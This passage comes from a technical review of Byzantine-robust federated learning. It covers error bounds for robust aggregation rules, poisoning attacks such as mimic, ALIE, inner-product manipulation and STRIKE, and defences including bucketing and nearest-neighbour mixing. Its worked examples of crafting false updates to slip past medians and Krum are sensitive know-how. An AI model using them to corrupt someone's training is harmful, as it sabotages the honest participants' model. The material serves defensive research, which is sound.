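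All four combinations failed to converge once the Byzantine fraction passed one quarter. The older theory, which put the breakdown point at one half, did not explain these failures. However, the test locates the threshold only roughly, because it included no fractions between 3 in 13 (23%) and 4 in 14 (29%).

The result also does not confirm the formula. A threshold of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but the experiment did not establish that value of B² independently. Because the gradients of logistic regression are bounded, some finite G works with B = 0, and the error cannot grow without limit as it does in the proof. The experiment shows that four standard defences can fail with the fraction of attackers well below one half when each client holds one class, but not that every algorithm would fail there.

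A finite G can still be too large to be useful. To compare the two conditions on the same task, Allouah and colleagues measured the honest gradients at 101 points on a line between the trained model and a very distant one, whose parameters were all 10,000. They then chose the pair G and B that gave the smallest error bound. The bound with G alone was extremely large compared with the bound using both. These are only estimates, since the gradients may differ more at points off the line, but they illustrate why a single G is a poor description, as it has to hold over the whole parameter space, including regions that training never reaches.

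Least squares allows a closer comparison, because μ and L can be computed exactly from the data. A first test used seven honest clients with one data point each and three Byzantine clients. Training with NNM and the trimmed mean converged under four attacks, although no finite G exists for least squares in general.

A second test had 20 honest clients, again with one point each, and between one and 19 Byzantine clients. Here Allouah and colleagues compared the measured excess loss with a version of their upper bound for convex losses:

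(3κ/μ) · (variance of the honest gradients at the optimum).

On a logarithmic scale, the measured and predicted curves had similar shapes, and the bound was most reliable when there were few attackers. When attackers made up more than a quarter of clients, the bound exceeded the untrained model's loss, so it was uninformative. The authors attribute this to loose constants in the proof.

The agreement is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because the researchers calculated κ from the same training runs, as the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance. A real server could not calculate κ this way because it would need to know which clients are honest. The test supports the form of the bound, but it does not let an operator calculate the error in advance.

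### How many gradients does training need?

The limits so far describe the error that remains however long training runs. Shi and colleagues separate this error floor from the part of the error that shrinks with more computation, and ask how quickly that part can shrink. They assume a uniform bound G, so B = 0.

Their unit of cost is one query, in which every honest client computes a gradient on one random example. Such a gradient is noisy, with variance at most σ². Suppose the server wants the gradient norm to be within ε of the floor. For losses with curvature between μ and L, the number of queries must be at least of the order of

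κσ²/ε² + σ²/((n − f)ε²) + √(L/μ) · log(μR/ε),

where R is the distance from the starting model to the optimum. The last term is the cost of training without noise. The middle one is the cost of averaging out the noise, and it falls as more honest clients share the work.

The first term is due to robustness, and it does not fall when clients join, because a robust rule's permitted error depends on how widely individual updates spread around their average. Extra clients do not reduce that spread. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are Byzantine and κ has its smallest possible value, 1/3. If both noise terms have the same hidden constant, they add up to about 0.40σ²/ε². With 400 attackers among 2,000 clients, the sum is still about 0.33σ²/ε². Having a hundred times as many clients reduces the number of queries by only 16%, whereas without attackers it would cut the noise term by a factor of 100.

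The proof starts the model at a point where the true gradient is 2ε. If each client averages m examples, the noise variance falls to about σ²/m, and the aggregation rule's permitted squared error falls to about κσ²/m. While this permitted error exceeds 4ε², the rule can return zero at every step and still satisfy the bound set by κ, so the model never moves. To prevent this, each client must average at least about κσ²/(4ε²) examples.

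Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the two noise terms grow with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Halving the target ε then takes sixteen times as many queries instead of four times as many.

These lower bounds apply to the worst rule with a given κ, so a well-chosen rule may need fewer queries. For clients with identical data, Shi and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound for the best possible rule, with δ² in place of κ. When one client in five is Byzantine, δ² is 0.04, while κ is at least 0.33.

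The same paper presents training methods that come close to its lower bounds by combining accelerated gradient descent with averaging over several examples. For non-convex losses, they match the bounds up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, they closely match the bound's dependence on ε, but their guaranteed floor is higher by a factor of √(L/μ). This factor is ten if the loss curves 100 times as much in its most curved direction as in its least curved.

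### Error floors that depend on the rule

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, bring noisy gradients and (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity together. For ordinary training with any rule of coefficient κ, they prove an error floor in the squared gradient of at most the order of

κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²).

If the clients send worker momentum, a running average of their past gradients, the σ² term disappears because averaging over time removes the noise. Averaging does not remove the differences between clients' data, so an error floor of the order of κG²/(1 − κB²) remains.

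They also prove that this second floor cannot be improved when only κ is known about the rule. For any G, B and κ with κB² < 1, there is a set of honest losses and a rule with that κ for which the squared gradient stays at or above a constant times κG²/(1 − κB²). In every round, the rule in the proof makes an error within its permitted limit, chosen so that the errors add up instead of cancelling. Training therefore settles at the optimum of a distorted loss.

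This lower bound has a narrower scope than the one from Allouah and colleagues, which holds for every algorithm. With one Byzantine client in five and B² = 0.5, the limit for every algorithm is on the order of 0.4G², while the limit for the worst rule with κ = 1 is on the order of 2G². A server using a rule with κ = 1 might still do much better than the second limit, since a real median or Krum need not make the errors of the specially built rule. Proving this would require knowing more about the rule than its κ.

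Ruan and colleagues illustrated the formula in a simulation with one parameter and no Byzantine clients. They constructed a rule whose squared error was always exactly κ times the variance, and tried κ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The final error rose with B² in each case, and a larger κ narrowed the range of B² in which training worked. The floor in the formula, κG²/(1 − κB²), behaves the same way. With κ = 0.1, it rises from 0.1G² at B² = 0 to 0.2G² at B² = 5 and G² at B² = 9, and there is no guarantee at B² = 10.

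## How do attackers exploit differences between honest clients?

The limits in the previous section describe the worst case, not how much damage a particular attack does to a particular defence. Researchers measure that damage by attacking the defences. When client data differ, most of their attacks rely on the principle that the more widely honest updates spread, the further a false update can lie from their average without standing out.

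The two earlier sets of honest values both average 1. With 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever a fifth client sends. With −2, 0, 2 and 4, a fifth client can put the median anywhere from 0 to 2, so it can differ from the honest average by up to 1 instead of 0.1. The fifth client doesn't need an extreme value to do this, since sending −2, the same value as one honest client, lowers the median to 0.

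### Copying an honest client

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed for heterogeneous data, all Byzantine clients copy the update of one honest client, so every message is one an honest client could plausibly send. Deleting exact duplicates would stop the simplest version of the attack, but not one that adds a little noise to each copy. The attack does harm by giving the copied client extra weight. With 20 honest clients and five Byzantine ones, the share of the copied update in a plain average rises from 5% to 24%.

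Attackers can exploit Krum by copying one honest client's update. Suppose five of 25 clients are attackers and all five send the same copy. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the 18 closest others, then selects the update with the lowest score. If all honest updates are the same distance d apart, the copied update scores 13d² because five of its neighbours are at distance zero, while every other honest update scores 18d². Krum therefore selects the copied update and ignores the other 19 honest clients.

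Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with the same numbers of clients. For the heterogeneous case, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so each honest client had images of only one or two digits. The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs.

| Rule | Identically distributed data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
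| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

The copied client's extra weight does little harm when data are identically distributed, because that client resembles all the others, but when data differ between clients, the three rules that look for a typical update lose between 14 and 53 percentage points. The figure for the geometric median is the least certain, with a standard deviation of about nine points across runs.

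The plain average does best because the copies are never extreme, and centered clipping treats any update within its radius the same way the average does. The plain average is still unsafe, because a single huge vector would ruin it.

The attackers observe the honest clients' updates for about one pass through the training data and find the direction in which these updates vary most. They then copy the client whose updates lie furthest in that direction.

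### Shifting every parameter slightly

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters can do more damage than a few large ones. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and all send the same value, μ − zσ or μ + zσ, where z sets the strength of the attack. Later papers call this attack ALIE or LIE.

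To choose z, the attackers work out how many honest values must be higher than theirs for the false value to become the median. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine and they send μ + zσ. If two honest values are higher, those two and the 24 false values form a majority, so the median is μ + zσ. In a normal distribution, 4% of values, or two in 50, lie more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attackers can use z = 1.75.

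Baruch and colleagues tested a weaker shift of one standard deviation (σ) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 51 clients, about 20% of them Byzantine, had identically distributed data. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack caused a relative drop in accuracy of 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean and 66% with Krum. Averaging dilutes the shift to about 0.2σ, whereas Krum may select a false update and apply the whole shift.

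The experiments also suggest that disagreement among honest clients helps attackers even when the clients' data are alike. When every client shifted its parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST. Baruch and colleagues attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to greater disagreement among clients on that harder task.

Heterogeneous data increase σ, so the same z produces a larger shift. For 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, Karimireddy and colleagues calculate z ≈ 0.25. If the honest values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, subtracting 0.25σ from their average of 1 gives a false value of 0.96. If the honest values are −2, 0, 2 and 4, the average is also 1 but the false value is 0.44, which is closer to the average than any honest value is. At z = 0.5, the false values would be 0.92 and −0.12, so the second would have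 the opposite sign from the honest average.

However, ALIE's formula for z may not give the most damaging value when client data differ. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, notes that ALIE assumes identically distributed clients whose values follow a normal distribution. Clients that hold only a few classes each can produce a very different distribution.

### Reversing the direction of training

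The early guarantees limit the distance between the rule's output and the true gradient, but *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that this does not ensure progress. Training makes progress only if the two point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product is positive. Near the optimum the true gradient is small, so even a modest error can reverse the output's direction.

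In inner-product manipulation (IPM), the Byzantine clients send the honest average multiplied by a negative number, −ε. Suppose two of them use ε = 0.1 against four honest clients whose values average 1, so both send −0.1. If the honest values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the median of all six is 0.85, and training continues almost normally. If the honest values are −2, 0, 2 and 4, the median is −0.05, and the server takes a small step in the wrong direction.

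Xie and colleagues proved a condition under which attackers can reverse the coordinate-wise median. With 12 Byzantine clients out of 25, attackers can do this if every component of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 times the standard deviation of the honest gradients. The proof assumes that all honest gradients have the same expected value, so the spread is only sampling noise. Differences between clients' data widen the spread, and attackers can then reverse the median while the model is still far from its optimum.

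Krum is vulnerable to a small ε because a vector near zero can be closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other. For example, two honest gradients of length 1 at right angles are about 1.41 apart, but a vector near zero is only about 1 from each. When honest clients' gradients point in many different directions, a tiny vector pointing the wrong way can have the best score. *SpectralKrum* (2025) similarly warns that Krum may select a centrally placed attack as if it were the honest consensus when client data differ.

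### Hiding in the densest cluster

Many robust rules give more weight to updates that lie close together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* that the densest cluster of honest updates may not surround the average of all honest updates. They call this gradient skew.

Suppose six honest clients send 0 and three send 6, so the honest average is 2. If three Byzantine clients also send 0, nine of the twelve clients send the same value. As in the earlier example behind the lower limit on κ, any rule with a finite κ must then return 0, and the three honest clients at 6 have no influence.

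To show that skew occurs in practice, Liu, Chen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and plotted the honest gradients from six rounds of training. In the plots, a dense group of gradients lay away from the average. The plots are weak evidence on their own because they use a nonlinear method to reduce the gradients to two dimensions. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the plotted average may not be the average of the plotted points.

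The STRIKE attack has two stages. The attackers first select the n − 2f honest updates that lie furthest in the direction from the honest average to the coordinate-wise median, where a dense cluster is likely to be. They then shift their false updates away from the honest average, but keep each one no further from any selected update than the two most distant selected updates are from each other.

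The main test compared STRIKE with six older attacks, including mimic, ALIE and IPM. Two others, Min-Max and Min-Sum, push a false update as far from the honest average as a distance limit allows. Min-Max keeps the false update closer to every honest update than the two most distant honest updates are to each other, and Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of its distances from the honest updates.

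One client in five was Byzantine. The datasets included CIFAR-10, split among 50 clients using a Dirichlet distribution (α = 0.5), and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client is a different writer. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging older attack and under STRIKE for five of the seven defences. The DnC defence removes updates that lie far out along the direction of greatest variation.

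| Defence | CIFAR-10, worst older attack | CIFAR-10, STRIKE | FEMNIST, worst older attack | FEMNIST, STRIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 47.6% | 42.9% | 62.1% | 22.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% | 48.3% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| Geometric median | 53.6% | 52.9% | 66.2% | 39.4% |
| Centered clipping | 51.0% | 50.7% | 72.1% | 18.9% |
| DnC | 60.8% | 59.2% | 75.4% | 17.6% |

None of the seven defences was best against STRIKE on every dataset. DnC was the strongest on CIFAR-10 and on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where it kept 53.4% accuracy. On FEMNIST, DnC was among the weakest and the coordinate-wise median did best. STRIKE was still damaging when the server applied NNM before the defence.

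However, the comparison favours STRIKE. According to the longer version of *Exploit Gradient Skewness* (2025), the researchers tried eight strengths of STRIKE against each defence and reported the most damaging, but fixed ALIE at z = 1.5 and IPM at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, STRIKE leads the best older attack by less than two percentage points for five of the seven defences, so this difference in tuning alone might explain those leads. It is less likely to explain the 58-point lead against DnC on FEMNIST. The reported accuracies are also the highest reached at any time during training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

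In another test against the DnC defense, STRIKE's lead over the other attacks shrank as the clients' data became more alike. Gradient skew would produce this pattern, since gradients are less skewed when clients have similar data.

### Recalibrating the older attacks

The older attacks ALIE and IPM may look weaker than they are when their settings are fixed. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) adjusts them to the larger variance of heterogeneous updates. This made them much more effective, and they often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum, which the paper classes as specialized attacks for heterogeneous data. In experiments with several ways of dividing the data, existing defences could degrade dramatically.

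The results from Liu, Chen and colleagues are consistent with this ranking. On FEMNIST, even ALIE with a fixed z did more damage than both Min-Max and Min-Sum against three of the seven defences, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Their experiments do not show whether STRIKE would keep its lead over a recalibrated ALIE or IPM.

Other researchers now tune the strength of attacks in their tests. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) searches for the strength of ALIE and IPM that does the most harm. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* runs such a search for IPM in every round, choosing the strength ε that moves the aggregation rule's output furthest from the honest average.

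Defences can fail completely in tests with a large share of attackers. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested several rules on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data with three Byzantine clients out of ten. Under the most damaging attack, accuracy frequently fell to about 10%, no better than random guessing. The paper's own rule, which scores updates by both their closeness and their dissimilarity, kept a higher worst-case accuracy than all the others.

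Attackers can use different methods at the same time. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), six or twelve of the 25 clients were Byzantine, and between them they used six different attacks at once. Every rule lost accuracy as the clients' data became more heterogeneous.

### How much must the attackers know?

These attacks assume knowledge that a real attacker may not have:

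| Attack | Information about honest updates |
|---|---|
| Mimic | One client's current update, and earlier updates from all honest clients to choose the target |
| ALIE | The mean and standard deviation of each parameter |
| IPM | The average, plus the server's rule if the attacker tunes ε against it |
| STRIKE | Every honest update in the current round |

ALIE originally needed the least access. Baruch and colleagues had the attackers estimate μ and σ from the data of the clients they controlled. This works if those clients are representative, but they may not be when data is heterogeneous. For example, five compromised phones belonging to one group of friends would give a poor estimate of how much all users differ. In the MNIST tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, the Byzantine clients avoided this problem because they had access to the entire training set.

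Attackers who can't see honest updates, for example because each client encrypts its messages to the server, can only approximate most of these attacks. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how much harm a typical attacker would do. They are better evidence about the defences, because a rule that fails against a well-informed attacker is not robust against clients that may know everything.

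A good result is harder to interpret because it depends on how the researchers implemented the attack. In *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), the "ALIE-style" attackers do not coordinate, see other clients' updates or adapt to the defence. A rule that withstands them might still fail against the original ALIE, in which all the attackers send the same carefully chosen value.

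## Does mixing updates before aggregation help?

Most attacks in the previous section work because honest updates lie far apart. Before applying a robust rule, a server can average some of the updates with one another. These averages usually differ less than the original updates, so a false value must lie closer to the honest ones to pass as one of them. Bucketing averages random groups of updates, while nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) averages updates that lie close together. A server can use either method before any of the usual robust rules.

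### Averaging in random groups

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, adds two steps before the robust rule:

1. The server shuffles the n updates and divides them into groups of s. The last group may be smaller.
2. It averages the updates in each group.
3. It applies the robust rule to the n/s averages (rounded up) instead of the n updates.

Suppose four honest clients send 0, 2, 4 and 6, with an average of 3 and a variance of 5. Averaging them in pairs gives 1 and 5, 2 and 4, or 3 and 3, depending on the pairing, so the variance falls to 4, 1 or 0. In general, Karimireddy and colleagues show that averaging honest updates in groups of s reduces the expected squared distance between inputs by a factor of s. The expected value of each all-honest group is still the honest average, so the method doesn't systematically bias the result towards some honest clients over others.

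However, one false update spoils the average of its whole group. If the attackers all land in different groups of s clients, the number of false inputs stays the same while the total number of inputs falls by a factor of s, so the Byzantine fraction rises from δ to about sδ. With 25 clients, five of them attackers, and groups of two, this happens in about 63% of random groupings. Five of the 13 averages are then false, which is 38% instead of 20%.

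The group size should therefore depend on how many false inputs the rule can handle. Karimireddy and colleagues set the group size to s = ⌊δmax/δ⌋, where δmax is the largest Byzantine fraction the rule tolerates, δ is the actual fraction, and the brackets mean rounding down. The geometric median tolerates any fraction below one half, so δmax can be 0.49. If two of 100 clients are Byzantine, s is then 24, which leaves five averages, of which at most two are false. If 20 are Byzantine, s is only 2.

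With this choice, grouping cuts the honest variance to roughly δ/δmax of its original value. The rule's squared error is at most a constant times that reduced variance, so the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to δ, the optimal order. The median, the geometric median and Krum cannot achieve this alone. Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that κ is at least 1/3 for all three, even with one attacker among a million clients.

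An earlier version of the method, called resampling, made s copies of every update and divided the copies into n groups of s. One attacker could contaminate up to s of the n groups, the same share as with bucketing. The two versions converged at almost the same rate in tests. Bucketing requires less computation because the robust rule has fewer inputs to process.

### What bucketing does against copied updates

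Karimireddy and colleagues repeated the mimic test from the previous section using groups of two, again with heterogeneous data and five attackers among 25 clients.

| Rule | Accuracy without bucketing | Accuracy with groups of two |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The geometric median comes close to the 92.7% that plain averaging reaches under this attack. Krum remains far behind because it returns the average of only one pair in each round. The theory doesn't cover Krum here either, because its proof requires a Byzantine fraction below one quarter after grouping. With one attacker in five, the formula therefore gives s = 1, which only shuffles the updates.

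In a separate test, the attackers used label flipping, which means they trained on false labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always selected a Byzantine client's update. With buckets of two or three, its selections were spread more evenly over the clients.

Larger groups may not be worth the extra contamination. When Karimireddy and colleagues tested centered clipping against inner-product manipulation (IPM) with 53 clients, larger groups sped up convergence, but groups of two were good enough and still worked as the share of attackers approached 25%. The researchers recommend groups of two, a mild form of bucketing.

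### Averaging with the nearest neighbours

In NNM, the server measures the distance between every pair of updates. It then replaces each update xᵢ with

yᵢ = (1/(n − f)) · (sum of the n − f updates closest to xᵢ, including xᵢ itself),

and applies a robust rule to y₁, …, yₙ. The number of inputs remains n. However, a false update can now enter the averages of many honest clients, whereas in bucketing it enters only one group.

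The proof that this is safe relies on a comparison between two sets of updates. For an honest client i, one set contains the n − f neighbours of xᵢ and the other contains the n − f honest updates. At most f members of each set are missing from the other. Any false update among the neighbours is at least as close to xᵢ as the honest updates left out, so replacing them can't move the average very far. Allouah and colleagues show that the squared distance between yᵢ and the honest average is at most

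(4f/(n − f)) · (average squared distance from xᵢ to the honest updates).

Averaged over all honest clients, the second factor is twice the honest variance. The average squared distance between the honest yᵢ and the original honest average is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) times that variance. This covers both the remaining spread of the mixed updates and any shift in their average. Applying a rule with coefficient κ adds a factor of κ + 1, which gives the bound from the earlier section on error limits:

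κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

The bound holds for every possible set of updates, because NNM involves no random choices. Bucketing reduces the variance only on average over the shuffles. If four honest clients send 0, 0, 6 and 6, one of the three possible pairings puts equal values together. The averages are then 0 and 6, and the variance is still 9. Allouah and colleagues prove that for any grouping there are honest updates whose variance it doesn't reduce. Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, so some rounds will have an unfavourable grouping, and an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds.

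With noisy gradients, the convergence guarantee for NNM also holds only on average, over the random choice of each client's examples and of the final model. Bucketing adds the randomness of its shuffles, which remains even if clients compute exact gradients.

NNM adds computation of order dn² for n updates with d parameters each. With 100 clients and ten million parameters, the server compares 4,950 pairs of updates, which takes about 50 billion subtractions per round. Ten times as many clients would require about a hundred times as many subtractions. Krum needs computation of the same order, but the coordinate-wise median needs only about dn operations. Allouah and colleagues suggest approximate nearest-neighbour searches to reduce the computation.

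### A case where mixing helps and one where it hurts

The honest clients again send 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the correct result is their mean, 3. A fifth client is Byzantine. NNM averages each update with its three nearest neighbours.

If the attacker sends 20, every honest client's nearest neighbours are the other honest clients, so all four honest updates become 3. The attacker's update becomes the average of 20, 6, 4 and 2, which is 8. The median of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8 is 3, the same as the honest average. Without mixing, the median would be 4.

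If the attacker sends 7 instead, the false value is closer to some honest clients than other honest values are:

| Original update | Four nearest updates | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6, 7 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 6, 7 | 4.75 |
| 7 (false) | 2, 4, 6, 7 | 4.75 |

The median after mixing is 4.75, compared with 4 without it, so mixing increases the error from 1 to 1.75. This happens because the false value displaces 0 from the averages for 4 and 6. The attacker can do more damage with a value just below 8, which moves the median to just below 5. If the false value is above 8, it is too far from 4 to enter that client's average, and the median returns to 3.

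Mixing has a different effect when the honest clients fall into two groups. Suppose they send 0, 0, 6 and 6, and the attacker copies one of the sixes. The plain median is 6, twice the honest average of 3. After mixing, the two zeros become 3 and the three sixes become 4.5, so the median is 4.5, which halves the error. But an attacker who knows that the server uses NNM can undo almost all of this gain by sending a value just below 12, which brings the median back to nearly 6.

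These examples don't contradict the theorem, because a worst-case bound limits the largest possible error without guaranteeing an improvement on every input. With one attacker in five, the bound itself is worse after mixing. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* gives the condition under which NNM lowers the proved coefficient:

δ < κ/(8 + 9κ).

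The right-hand side is always below 1/9, so the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if fewer than one client in nine is Byzantine. The next table applies the bound to the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, using the coefficient that Allouah and colleagues prove for both.

| Byzantine clients | Upper limit on κ, median alone | Upper limit on κ, NNM then median | Smallest κ any rule could have |
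|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.08 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 20 | 4.46 | 2.30 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 10 | 5.06 | 5.39 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 5 | 7.11 | 16.2 | 0.33 |

NNM lowers the upper limit on the coefficient by a factor of ten when one client in 100 is an attacker, but more than doubles it when one in five is. Because these are upper limits, the true coefficients may be much smaller and may rank differently.

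### How the two methods compare in training

In experiments, NNM often helps even when the bound doesn't guarantee it. Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST, using a very lopsided Dirichlet split (α = 0.1) across 17 clients, four of them Byzantine. All clients sent worker momentum. The attacks were optimized versions of ALIE and IPM, plus label flipping, sign flipping and mimic. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table shows each defence's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most.

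| Rule | Neither method | Bucketing | NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

NNM gives the highest worst-case accuracy with every rule, although 24% of the clients are Byzantine, well above the one-in-nine limit. For the two medians, the measured accuracy improves greatly even though the proved upper bound on κ rises from 8.3 to 23 in this setting. The trimmed mean's improvement is also puzzling, because its coefficient already has the optimal order without NNM. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing average cases instead of worst cases might explain it.

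NNM isn't the best choice against every attack. Under ALIE, the geometric median alone reached 92.0% accuracy, compared with 81.3% after NNM. With the geometric median, bucketing also beat NNM by 5.0 percentage points under sign flipping, 2.0 under label flipping and 0.5 under mimic. An operator who knew which attack to expect might therefore leave NNM out. With the other three rules, NNM had the highest average accuracy under each of the five attacks.

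Bucketing raised the coordinate-wise median from 64.0% to 94.4% against mimic, but it lowered the geometric median from 92.0% to 39.8% under ALIE. A likely reason is that bucketing increases the share of inputs that are contaminated. In groups of two, 17 clients give nine averages, and in about two thirds of random groupings four of the nine contain an attacker. The median and the trimmed mean have identical results after bucketing because the trimmed mean drops the four highest and four lowest of the nine values, which leaves only the median.

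The overall ranking is more certain than the exact figures, which are the highest accuracies reached during training, averaged over five runs. Accuracy varied widely between runs with bucketing. The coordinate-wise median, for example, averaged 42.8% with a standard deviation of 21 points.

The same researchers also tested CIFAR-10 with two Byzantine clients out of 17 and more moderate differences between clients (α = 1). Under ALIE, the two medians with bucketing ended near 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, while the NNM versions did far better. Even at α = 10, where the clients' data were much more alike, the coordinate-wise median with bucketing stayed at 10% and the geometric median with bucketing reached barely 30%. Label flipping was a much weaker attack, and all the methods reached good accuracy under it.

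The group size probably put bucketing at a disadvantage in the CIFAR-10 test. According to the paper, the median and the trimmed mean again became identical, which implies groups of four and therefore five averages, two of which may be corrupted. Four is the largest size the theory allows for 17 clients and two attackers, but Karimireddy and colleagues recommend groups of two. Smaller groups might have done better against ALIE.

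Allouah and colleagues also measured the aggregation error at each step on CIFAR-10, relative to the spread of the honest updates. The error was consistently lower and steadier with NNM than with bucketing. This supports their explanation that unfavourable groupings make bucketing unreliable, though NNM's larger groups may also have contributed to the difference.

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, which proposes a competitor to both methods, provides a second comparison. The experiment used MNIST, 20 clients and a version of IPM with vectors longer than the honest ones. Half of the data were sorted by digit before being divided among the clients, and the rest were spread evenly. Rules with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers, whereas the same rules without bucketing tolerated at least six. With groups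 of two, failure would be expected at five attackers, because they contaminate half of the ten averages in about 52% of random groupings.

NNM kept accuracy high with up to nine attackers in that test. When the researchers fixed the share of attackers at 30% and varied the share of sorted data, NNM improved most of the rules up to 60% sorted data, but the combinations failed above 80%. The paper attributes the failures to false updates entering the groups of nearest neighbours, as in the example where the attacker sends 7.

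### Do newer rules lower the error that theory guarantees?

A rule designed for heterogeneous data can have a smaller proved coefficient or require information that older rules don't. It can also score higher in tests without doing either.

Gradient splitting cuts each client's update into shorter pieces. The server applies an existing robust rule to each set of corresponding pieces and scores every client by how far its pieces are from the results. It then averages the n − f complete updates with the best scores. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023) compares four rules with and without splitting, under six attacks, on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Splitting raised the average accuracy in all 24 comparisons, by 1 to 57 percentage points. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across the six attacks.

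| Rule | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.6% | 59.3% |
| Geometric median | 49.5% | 59.4% |
| DnC | 5.6% | 63.0% |
| RBTM, a form of trimmed mean | 55.8% | 59.8% |

The large gain for DnC comes from one attack that almost completely defeated the original rule. Under the other five attacks, splitting improved DnC by 5 to 10 points. These results show that the method helps against known attacks, but they can't establish a smaller κ, which must hold for every possible input. The method also leaves out f clients each round, and those may include honest clients with unusual data.

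The truncated-quadratic rule from 2026 modifies centered clipping. Instead of shortening an update that lies beyond the radius τ, it ignores that update:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v), summed over the clients with ‖xᵢ − v‖ ≤ τ.

The server repeats this step several times in each round. In the first section's five-client example, the truncated-quadratic rule drops the −9 and returns 1.0, the honest average, whereas centered clipping returned 0.9.

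This advantage doesn't translate into a smaller proved coefficient. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* proves the same limit for both rules:

κ ≤ 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))).

With one Byzantine client in 20, this is 0.35, about the same as for the trimmed mean. With one in five, it is 4.0, compared with 2.7 for the trimmed mean and a theoretical minimum of 0.33.

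The paper also calculates the bias that distant outliers cause in centered clipping. If the outliers all pull in the same direction and aren't too numerous, the squared bias is δ/(1 − 2δ) times the honest variance. This factor equals f/(n − 2f), the smallest κ that any rule can have. The truncated-quadratic rule removes this bias when the false updates are far away, but an attacker who stays within the radius can still cause an error. The lower limit on κ means that no rule can prevent such errors entirely.

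The guarantee also depends on information the server lacks, because the formula for τ uses the true average and variance of the honest updates. In practice, the server substitutes the coordinate-wise median for the average and estimates the variance from each parameter's median distance to that median. On MNIST, these estimates worked about as well as the true values. But they can fail when clients split into two groups. In the earlier example with eleven clients at +1 and ten at −1, the median distance from the median is 0, so the estimated variance is also 0, although the true variance is almost 1.

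In tests without mixing, the truncated-quadratic rule had a much better worst case than its competitors. With six of 20 clients Byzantine and half of the MNIST data sorted by digit, its lowest accuracy across six attacks was 93.4%. The coordinate-wise median was next with 86.8%. The geometric median fell below 10%, as did a rule based on the Huber loss, which the paper proves equivalent to centered clipping. But the Huber rule did slightly better than the truncated-quadratic rule under the less conspicuous attacks, with 95.1% against 93.4% under ALIE and 96.3% against 95.0% under mimic.

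The truncated-quadratic rule also beat the NNM combinations at every tested number of attackers and level of heterogeneity, but those comparisons used only the IPM attack with long vectors. With six attackers, each false vector was seven times as long as the honest average, which suits a rule that discards distant updates. A comparison with NNM would be more informative under ALIE or mimic, whose false updates stay close to the honest ones.

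BR-DRAG, also from 2026, changes the assumptions openly by giving the server a small set of vetted data. It builds on a method called DRAG, which *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* introduces for training without attackers. DRAG pulls each update g toward a reference direction r:

v = (1 − λ)·g + λ·(‖g‖/‖r‖)·r, where λ = c·(1 − cosine of the angle between g and r).

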